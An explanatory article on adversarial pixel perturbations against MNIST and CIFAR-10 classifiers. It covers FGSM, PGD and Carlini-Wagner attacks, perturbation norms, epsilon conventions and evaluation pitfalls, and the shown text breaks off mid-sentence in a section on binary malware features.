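# Adversarial perturbations of pixel values in MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers

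## What does a classifier see in an MNIST or CIFAR-10 image, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that makes a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. In image recognition, the change slightly raises or lowers pixel values, and the altered picture usually looks much like the original to a person. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a cat "dog" after the change, even though a person can still see that it shows a cat. Researchers have studied the effect in image classifiers since 2013, and much of that work uses two collections of small labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

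### The images as numbers

MNIST contains 70,000 images, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each image is a grid of 28 rows and 28 columns. The file stores one whole number from 0 to 255 per pixel, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. Zero means white background and 255 means black ink. The original scans, from the US standards agency NIST, contained only black and white. Greys appeared when the makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a 20×20 box and the software smoothed its edges. They then centred the digit in the 28×28 grid, which leaves a border of background around it.

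Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They are divided evenly into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. The binary version of the files lists all 1,024 red values first, then the green, then the blue. The colour of a single pixel is therefore stored in three separate places in the list, and a perturbation can change one of these values without changing the other two.

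Before an image reaches a classifier, software usually divides every stored number by 255, which puts the values between 0 and 1. The *ToTensor* function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, does this. A stored 51 becomes 0.2, for example, and one step on the stored scale becomes 1/255, or roughly 0.0039. The scale matters when comparing papers, because taking a greyscale pixel from its maximum value to its minimum is a change of 255 on the stored scale but 1 on the new one.

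### Classifier, loss and input gradient

A classifier for either dataset is a function that takes the list of pixel values and returns ten numbers, one per class. In a neural network, layers of arithmetic produce ten raw scores, called logits. Softmax then turns these into ten values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and users read them as probabilities. The class with the largest value is the classifier's answer. The scores for a given image depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set by training.

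Training measures a classifier's error with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. Cross-entropy, a common loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. For an image of a 3, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier assigns "3" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigns 0.1.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes training as a long series of forward and backward passes through the network. The forward pass produces an answer for an image whose label is known. The backward pass calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight changed. These rates form the gradient with respect to the weights. The training program uses this gradient to shift each weight slightly in the direction that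 lowers the loss, leaving the images unchanged.

An attacker reverses the roles. The weights now stay fixed and the image changes. The same kind of backward pass yields the input gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input value changes, with 784 entries for an MNIST image and 3,072 for one from CIFAR-10. Suppose an image had only three pixels and its input gradient were (2, −0.5, 0). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02. Raising the second by the same amount would lower the loss by about 0.005, so an attacker would darken or lighten it the other way. The third pixel would make no difference to a first approximation. For a small change δ to an image x, with input gradient g, the general rule is

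loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The rule is reliable only close to x, because in a neural network the gradient itself shifts as the image does.

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x, computed to make the classifier label x + δ incorrectly when it labels x correctly. The sum x + δ is called an adversarial example. Normally, the size of δ may not exceed a limit, the scale parameter ε, and every pixel value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, so a pixel at 0.95 can rise by no more than 0.05. MIT's *Lecture 11*, a set of course notes, uses "adversarial example" more broadly, for any input that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave. The narrower definition allows measurement because it sets an explicit limit.

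### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Limiting the size of a perturbation requires combining hundreds or thousands of separate changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list L∞, L2 and L0 as the widely used measures. L∞ is the largest change to any one value. L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. L0 is the number of values that changed.

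Adding the perturbation (0.1, −0.2, 0) to three pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.9). The largest change is 0.2, so L∞ is 0.2. The squared changes are 0.01, 0.04 and 0, which sum to 0.05, so L2 is √0.05, or about 0.224. Two values changed, so L0 is 2. The table compares this perturbation with a more even one and a more concentrated one.

| Perturbation of the three pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
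|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 3 |
| (+0.1, −0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.224 | 2 |
| (0, 0, −0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The first perturbation is the smallest by L∞ and the largest by L0. L∞ and L2 can also rank perturbations of a full image differently. Changing all 784 values of a digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ of 0.1 but an L2 of 2.8, since the square root of 784 is 28. Changing one background pixel from white to black gives 1 on both measures. L2 also depends on the number of values in the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an L2 of about 5.5. Readers therefore need to know both the measure and the dataset to interpret a limit such as 0.5.

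In a colour image, L0 can count either changed pixels or changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once whether only its red value has changed or all three of its values have. Counting values would give 1 in the first case and 3 in the second.

All of these numbers are rough substitutes for whether a person would still see the same thing, which is harder to define. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches human perception perfectly. For MNIST, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a rough argument for how much change is fair in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They point out that an MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and conclude that a classifier ought to cope with perturbations in a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. They add that people read such digits without difficulty. An L∞ limit of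 0.5 would be too large, because an attacker could then change every pixel of every digit to the same middle grey, and neither a person nor a model could tell the digits apart.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to label a 3 as any digit except 3. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class beforehand, such as 7. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call these attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific" because security researchers already used "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples.

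A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because only one of the nine wrong classes counts as success. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* considers only targeted attacks for this reason. An attacker can pick the target class at random, or try all nine and report the easiest or the hardest. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes, robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder claim for a defender to meet, because it rules out every wrong answer at once.

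Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker has neither, but can submit images and observe the labels or probabilities the classifier returns. Biggio and Roli sort the many intermediate cases by whether the attacker knows the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. They also caution against taking "black box" too literally, since anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures it learned from.

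A black-box attacker can often succeed with that partial knowledge by training a substitute classifier on similar images, computing perturbations against it and trying them on the real target. Many of these perturbations also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer. Because of transfer, keeping the weights secret offers less protection than it seems to, so Carlini and Wagner consider the white-box assumption realistic as well as cautious.

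### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated limit. For example, if a hypothetical classifier labels 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attack then finds perturbations within the limit that make it mislabel 4,000 of those 9,500 images, its robust accuracy is 55%. The 500 images it already mislabeled count as failures without any attack.

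An image that withstands one attack may be misclassified under a better one, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true figure, which is the share of images for which no perturbation within the limit causes an error. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but much harder to carry out.

Accuracy under attack depends on the limit on perturbation size as well as on the attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a rising limit instead of reporting it at one point, since the classifier with the better clean accuracy may lose it faster. They also object to the common view that an adversarial example must use the smallest change that causes an error. Searching for that change shows how sensitive a classifier is, but a security test should assume that a real attacker would use the full change allowed to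 cause a confident mistake.

### Where the idea came from

The usual account begins with deep networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, credits the first empirical observation to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Biggio and Roli dispute this and trace the field back to at least 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word.

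Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy had worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against one such classifier, and they wrongly attributed this to its nonlinearity. They had used an attack suited to linear classifiers, so they could learn little from its failure about other kinds of attack.

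In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to attack both linear and nonlinear classifiers. Their main subject was PDF malware, but they opened with a demonstration on MNIST. They trained a linear classifier on 100 images to separate 3s from 7s, with pixels scaled to the range 0 to 1, and altered a 3 until the classifier took it for a 7. They capped the total change, summed over all pixels, at 5,000 grey levels on the original 0-to-255 scale, or about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. The final image only weakly resembled a 7. When they added a term that favoured images similar to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of both digits.

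Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification, and the changes they found were almost invisible. According to Biggio and Roli, the team had expected the background or the shape of the object to change noticeably. Networks with different architectures or training images often misclassified the same altered image, which made it hard to attribute the errors to a peculiarity of any one network.

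The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation, along with a quick way to compute perturbations called the fast gradient sign method. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which small effects add up, and not because they are too nonlinear, as many had suspected. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels and every weight has magnitude 0.05. If each pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the score by about 0.14. The 28-fold difference comes entirely from choosing the sign of each pixel's change, which is why the definition requires the change to be computed.

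### Why these two datasets

MNIST and CIFAR-10 were created for purposes other than security research. LeCun and colleagues offered MNIST to people who wanted to try learning methods without much effort preparing data. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, researchers at the University of Toronto developed CIFAR-10 in 2009 to evaluate generative models. It later became a common benchmark for image classification.

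Several properties made MNIST and CIFAR-10 suitable for studying adversarial perturbations. Ordinary networks correctly label nearly all of the unmodified digits and the large majority of the photographs, so the perturbations cause most of the errors under attack. The classes do not overlap (Krizhevsky leaves pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck"), so a wrong label is clearly wrong. The images are also small, which saves time because attacks can require many gradient computations per image. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the entire test set for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 1,000 randomly chosen images for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers also kept using the two datasets because a new defence is easiest to compare with old ones on the same images. When *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness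 with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) re-examined 35 published defences, MNIST and CIFAR-10 were two of its four datasets.

CIFAR-10 is more informative than MNIST. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined methods for detecting adversarial examples and found that those originally tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10. Some could not produce an accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, and others missed even simple attacks. The paper concludes that CIFAR-10 was a reasonable test of security at the time, but that MNIST was not sufficient on its own.

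## How is a perturbation computed, scaled and added to an image?

### The fast gradient sign method

From the input gradient, an attacker can read off which way to move each pixel to raise the loss. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker moves every pixel in that direction by the same amount, ε. The formula from Goodfellow and colleagues is

δ = ε · sign(g),

where g is the input gradient and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The attacker adds δ to the image x and then clips the result, which means replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the attack is very cheap.

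Under an L∞ limit, each pixel has its own allowance of ε, and moving one pixel less does not let the attacker move another more. As long as the loss behaves linearly, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry, whatever the entry's size. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a linear classifier that separates two classes, no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 this method raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

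For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts ε · sign(g) instead of adding it, so that the classifier's output moves towards that label.

The table works through four greyscale pixels with ε = 0.25. The gradient entries are invented.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient entry | ε · sign | Sum | After clipping | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
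| Background | 0 | +0.02 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Background | 0 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of a stroke | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Ink | 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.25 | 1.15 | 1 | +0.10 |

The second pixel has by far the largest gradient entry, but its value does not change. Background pixels are already at 0, so they can only increase, towards the value of ink. If the perturbation would lower a background pixel, clipping cancels the change. In this example, the linear rule predicts a rise in the loss of 0.355 before clipping and 0.07 after it.

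Suppose a CIFAR-10 pixel has stored values (200, 120, 250), the limit is 8 levels, and the gradient is positive for red and blue and negative for green. The pixel becomes (208, 112, 255), a slightly stronger purple. Blue rises by only 5 levels because it reaches the maximum of 255. On the scale from 0 to 1, the pixel goes from (0.784, 0.471, 0.980) to (0.816, 0.439, 1).

Since most of an MNIST image is background, clipping removes a substantial part of the perturbation. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, measured the clipped perturbations on 1,000 test digits. At ε = 8/255, changing all 784 pixels by the full amount would give an L2 length of 0.88, but the average after clipping was 0.67. Changing about 455 pixels by the full amount and leaving the other 329 unchanged would give the same length.

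An attacker working under an L2 limit can recover some of the perturbation size lost to clipping by scaling the perturbation up. This works because pixels that still have room to change can use the part of the limit that clipped pixels leave unused. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) discusses attacks that add random noise of a chosen size, which clipping then reduces. Earlier software searched for a scale that would give the right size after clipping, and the paper gives a way to calculate it directly. Scaling up does not help FGSM under L∞, because every pixel with room has already moved by ε.

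### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole distance to the limit ε, although the gradient may change well before that. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore took small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method changes each pixel by one stored level per step. It takes ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever is smaller, so a limit of 8 levels takes 10 steps.

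Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a close relative, projected gradient descent (PGD), which has since become a standard test. The attacker climbs the loss, and the word "descent" appears in the name because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. For an L∞ limit of ε and a step size of α, the algorithm is:

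1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel of the original image, and clip to the range 0 to 1.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the nearest value that is within ε.
5. Clip every pixel to the range 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

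If a pixel has an original value of 0.1, ε is 0.3 and α is 0.1, the projection allows values from −0.2 to 0.4 and the clipping allows values from 0 to 1, so the pixel must stay between 0 and 0.4. If the random start puts it at 0.3 and the first two gradients are positive, it moves to 0.4 and then to 0.5, and the projection returns it to 0.4. By the third step the other pixels have changed too, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, which would take it back to 0.3. PGD can therefore leave a pixel anywhere in its range, whereas FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range.

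Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3. These steps can change a pixel by at most 0.4 in total, which is not always enough to cross its permitted range. If the random start places a pixel 0.3 below its original value, the pixel can finish at most 0.1 above that value. With 100 steps, every pixel can cross its whole range. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 stored levels, they trained with 7 steps of 2 levels and tested with up to 20 steps.

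They also restarted the attack from new random points and counted it as successful if any run caused an error. The table gives the accuracy of two networks that they had made more resistant to attack by training them on perturbed images (adversarial training).

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
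| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

If Mądry and colleagues had tested only with FGSM, they would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Every attack in that column used the same limit on perturbation size and differed only in how thoroughly it searched within that limit.

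This kind of search could in principle get stuck at a poor local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence supports this for the networks they examined, although in the MNIST column 20 restarts still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The evidence cannot rule out rare perturbations that PGD misses, and checking every perturbation within the limit is computationally intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out.

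PGD needs two changes to work under an L2 limit. In step 3, the attacker divides the gradient by its L2 length and multiplies it by α, so pixels with larger gradients move further. In step 4, if δ is longer than ε, the attacker scales it down to length ε. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) used this version on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps of length 0.1 and a limit of 0.5.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

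In FGSM and PGD, the attacker fixes the size of the perturbation and tries to cause an error. The problem can also run the other way, with the attacker fixing the error and looking for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Szegedy and colleagues worked this way in 2013, and Carlini and Wagner developed the approach into a much stronger attack. For an image x and a chosen wrong label t, they want to

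minimise the size of δ, such that the classifier labels x + δ as t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

A gradient method cannot handle the condition on the label directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function f that measures how far the classifier is from answering t. It uses the logits:

f(x + δ) = max( (largest logit among the other classes) − (logit of t), −κ ).

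Suppose an image of a 3 has a logit of 9 for "3" and 4 for the target "7", with all the others lower. Then f is 5, the difference between the two logits. It falls to 0 when they are equal, and beyond that point the network classifies the image as a 7. κ sets how confident the misclassification should be: f stops falling when the logits are equal if κ = 0, and when "7" leads by 5 if κ = 5. High-confidence perturbations are useful for attacking a second network that the attacker cannot inspect.

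The L2 version of the attack then uses gradient descent to minimise

(L2 length of δ)² + c · f(x + δ).

The constant c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a successful one. Suppose the shortest perturbation that turns the 3 into a 7 has a length of 1.76, or 3.1 when squared. With c = 0.1, the unchanged image has a loss of only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is lower than 3.1, so the search favors leaving the image alone. With c = 2, the unchanged image has a loss of 10, so the perturbation gives the lower loss. If c is much larger, the early steps move toward the target label with little limit on size, and the resulting perturbation is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each.

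Their choice of f matters because the cross-entropy loss, which earlier attacks had used, works badly in this formulation. Its slope is tiny near the original image, where the network is confident. In their measurements, the typical slope grew from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ on the way to the adversarial example, a factor of roughly 500,000. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c can work throughout.

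The new image must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective function f avoids this but creates flat regions, where a pixel that has gone far past 1 has a gradient of zero, so the optimiser cannot bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel of the new image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1 for any w; w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives about 0.98. In their comparison, clipping after every step worked about as well as the tanh method when they used the best choices of f, and clipping inside f gave perturbations nearly a fifth larger.

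For L0, the attacker runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least at its original value, until the L2 attack fails. For L∞, penalising only the largest change works poorly because the penalty doesn't apply to a pixel that has changed almost as much, so the search alternates between the two pixels. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

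They tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, using undefended networks with a clean accuracy of 99.5% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10. The attacks reached a randomly chosen wrong label every time. These were the average sizes:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 13 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 |

The L∞ figures correspond to about 41 of the 255 stored levels on MNIST and 3.3 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 changes are so small that rounding to whole pixel levels needs care. FGSM reached the chosen label for only 42% of the MNIST images and 51% of the CIFAR-10 images, even though Carlini and Wagner tried many values of ε for each. The iterative version always succeeded, with average L∞ sizes of 0.19 on MNIST and 0.014 on CIFAR-10, so most of the improvement under L∞ came from taking many steps rather than from the new formulation.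 Carlini and Wagner's attack had a clearer advantage under L2. For the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, its perturbations had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack.

*AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. Two newer minimum-size methods ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DDN under L2 and σ-zero under L0.

### The usual limits and their units

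The usual L∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10. The usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports results for all three limits.

The L∞ limit for MNIST is almost ten times the limit for CIFAR-10, mainly because a digit can withstand much larger changes than a photograph can. The MNIST limit is nearly twice the average change that Carlini and Wagner needed to make an undefended network assign a randomly chosen wrong label, and the CIFAR-10 limit is about 2.4 times that average for CIFAR-10. Relative to what an undefended network withstands, the two tests are therefore closer in difficulty than the limits are in size.

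Both limits are conventions, and some papers use others. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST, so *SORA* (2026) overstates the convention when it describes 8/255 as the value that all previous work has used. *SORA* lowers the limit to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, another greyscale dataset, to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering what an image shows.

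Papers also give this limit on different scales. In a single paper, Mądry and colleagues use ε = 0.3 for MNIST, on the 0-to-1 scale, and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0-to-255 scale. The MNIST limit would be 76.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Readers can usually tell which scale a paper uses, because a limit above 1 would make no sense on the 0-to-1 scale.

Rounding causes a smaller discrepancy. Some papers round the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 to 0.031 and use the rounded value, which is 7.9/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, notes this for seven of the 99 entries in its CIFAR-10 L∞ table. The rounded limit is only about 1% smaller, but an attacker restricted to whole pixel levels could change each value by at most 7 levels instead of 8.

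### Converting a limit for standardised inputs

A more serious error can occur when a network does not take pixel values between 0 and 1. Software often standardises each colour channel first, by subtracting the channel's mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation, s. A change of ε in the pixel then becomes a change of ε/s in the network's input. Subtracting the mean does not affect the size of the change, because it shifts the original and altered values equally.

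For the red channel of CIFAR-10, the mean is about 0.49 and the standard deviation about 0.25. A perturbation limit of 8/255 in pixel values becomes about 0.125 in standardised values. A pixel of 0 becomes (0 − 0.49)/0.25 = −1.96 and a pixel of 1 becomes 2.04, so an attacker working with standardised values has to clip to that range. The green and blue channels have slightly different means and standard deviations, so each needs its own limit and range.

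If a researcher forgets to convert and applies 8/255 directly to the standardised values, the pixels change by only 0.25 × 8/255 = 2/255. The attack is then four times weaker than reported, and the classifier looks more robust than it is. The effect can be large. In the undefended MNIST networks that Ismalej and colleagues tested, accuracy under FGSM was 66.1% at 8/255 but 85.5% at 2/255. On MNIST, where the standard deviation is about 0.31, an unconverted limit of 0.3 allows a real change of only about 0.09.

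If the researcher forgets to convert the valid range and clips standardised values to the range 0 to 1, every pixel value below the mean is raised to the mean. For example, a red value of 0.2 standardises to −1.16, which clipping raises to 0, the equivalent of 0.49. This changes the value by 0.29, when the test is meant to allow a change of at most 0.031. The attack then looks far stronger than it is, because the clipping has erased much of the image.

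*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) studies classifiers that read images of gold-price data. Ma avoids both errors by always defining the limit on raw pixels between 0 and 1, and converts the limit and the valid range together when a model takes standardised inputs. Another solution is to make standardisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack handles only raw pixels. Mismatched preprocessing also makes attacks fail for no apparent reason. The *FAQ* for Foolbox, a library of attacks, gives it as an example of why a model may correctly classify an image that the library returned as adversarial.

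Older results can be hard to compare with newer ones because ε depends on how the pixels were scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their ε is therefore not a tenth of the pixel range and cannot be compared directly with 8/255.

### Comparing limits across norms

The meaning of a limit also depends on how the perturbation is measured. Changing all n pixel values by ε gives an L2 length of ε√n. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel value therefore allows an L2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows up to (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

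The L∞ and L2 limits each permit perturbations that the other forbids, so a classifier's score under one cannot replace its score under the other. Within an L2 length of 0.5, an attacker could change a single colour value by 0.5, or more than 127 stored levels, which the L∞ limit forbids. If the attacker changed all 3,072 values equally, each could change by only about 0.009, or 2.3 levels. The L∞ limit allows every value to change by 8 levels, but the L2 limit allows a change that large in at most 254 of them.

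*Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* sets its L2 limits by multiplying the L∞ limit ε by √n, where n is the number of pixel values in the image. This converts 0.1 to 2.8 on MNIST and 4/255 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The L2 limit allows every perturbation that the L∞ limit allows, and many more. On MNIST, an L2 limit of 2.8 allows an attack to turn seven background pixels completely to ink, whereas the L∞ limit allows each pixel only a tenth of that change. The L2 test is therefore harder for the classifier than the L∞ test.

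The square root is also why L2 limits grow with image size. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* calls 0.5 a relatively standard limit for CIFAR-10 and scales it roughly in proportion to √n for larger photographs, giving 3 for ImageNet.

A perturbation limit of ε = 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. Under L∞ on MNIST, an attacker can change every pixel by up to nearly a third of its range. Under L2, the limit is less than a fifth of the average perturbation length that Carlini and Wagner needed to make a classifier label a digit as a different, randomly chosen one. Under L0, which counts changed pixels, any limit below 1 allows no change.

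### How accuracy falls as ε grows

Ismalej and colleagues measured the accuracy of small undefended networks on MNIST at five L∞ limits. They trained the networks on only 1,000 digits, so even their accuracy on clean images was modest. The "proportional" attack in the table also uses a single gradient, but it moves only the pixel with the largest gradient entry by the full ε and moves the others less, in proportion to their own gradient entries. Both attacks stay within the same L∞ limit.

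| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under the proportional attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 86.8% |
| 8/255 | 66.1% | 83.8% |
| 16/255 | 29.6% | 76.6% |
| 32/255 | 3.8% | 51.4% |

Under FGSM, accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply between 8/255 and 32/255, well below the usual MNIST limit of 0.3 (76.5/255). The right-hand column shows that the norm and the limit do not fully define a test. At 8/255, the proportional attack's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.16 and lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 0.67 and 23.2 points for FGSM.

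Without a defence, better networks are not much more robust. Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network whose accuracy was 99.2% on unmodified digits and 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. The deeper network's average confidence in its predictions was 97.6%, against 79.3% for the simple classifier. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks.

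Like Biggio and Roli, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) favours reporting the whole curve of accuracy against ε, which it draws using attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. Once the smallest successful perturbation is known for each image, the accuracy at any limit is the share of images that need a larger one. Suppose five images need L∞ changes of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. Accuracy is then 60% at 4/255 (0.016) and 20% at 8/255 (0.031). The simplest way to draw the same curve with PGD is to run the attack again for every limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting the mean or median perturbation size for attacks without a limit, because their success rate should always be 100%.

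True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger limit permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. Accuracy measured with FGSM can stall or even rise, because FGSM always takes the full step and may overshoot the region where the classifier errs. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved their network's accuracy at a limit of 2 stored levels, but made little further difference until about 32. Accuracy approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either. The iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at every limit below 48.

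Measuring accuracy at large ε can show whether an attack is working properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises researchers to raise ε until accuracy reaches zero, and to suspect a faulty attack if it never does. On MNIST, an ε above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every digit the same grey, so no classifier should score much above 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

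## Why can every pixel be changed slightly when a binary malware feature cannot?

A stored pixel value can be any of 256 numbers, so an attacker can change it by a few hundredths of its range. Many malware detectors use binary features, which are 1 if a program has some property, such as permission to use the camera, and 0 if it does not. An attacker can only change such a feature completely. The attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images combine many tiny changes, which binary features do not allow. Detectors that use binary features are still easy to fool, but the attacks on them make a few large changes.

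### Many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides the class. Adding a perturbation δ to an image x changes the score w·x to

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

The shift, w·δ, is a sum of n terms of the form wᵢδᵢ, one for each input value. As in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker does best by moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the score, which makes each term ε|wᵢ|. If m is the mean absolute weight, then

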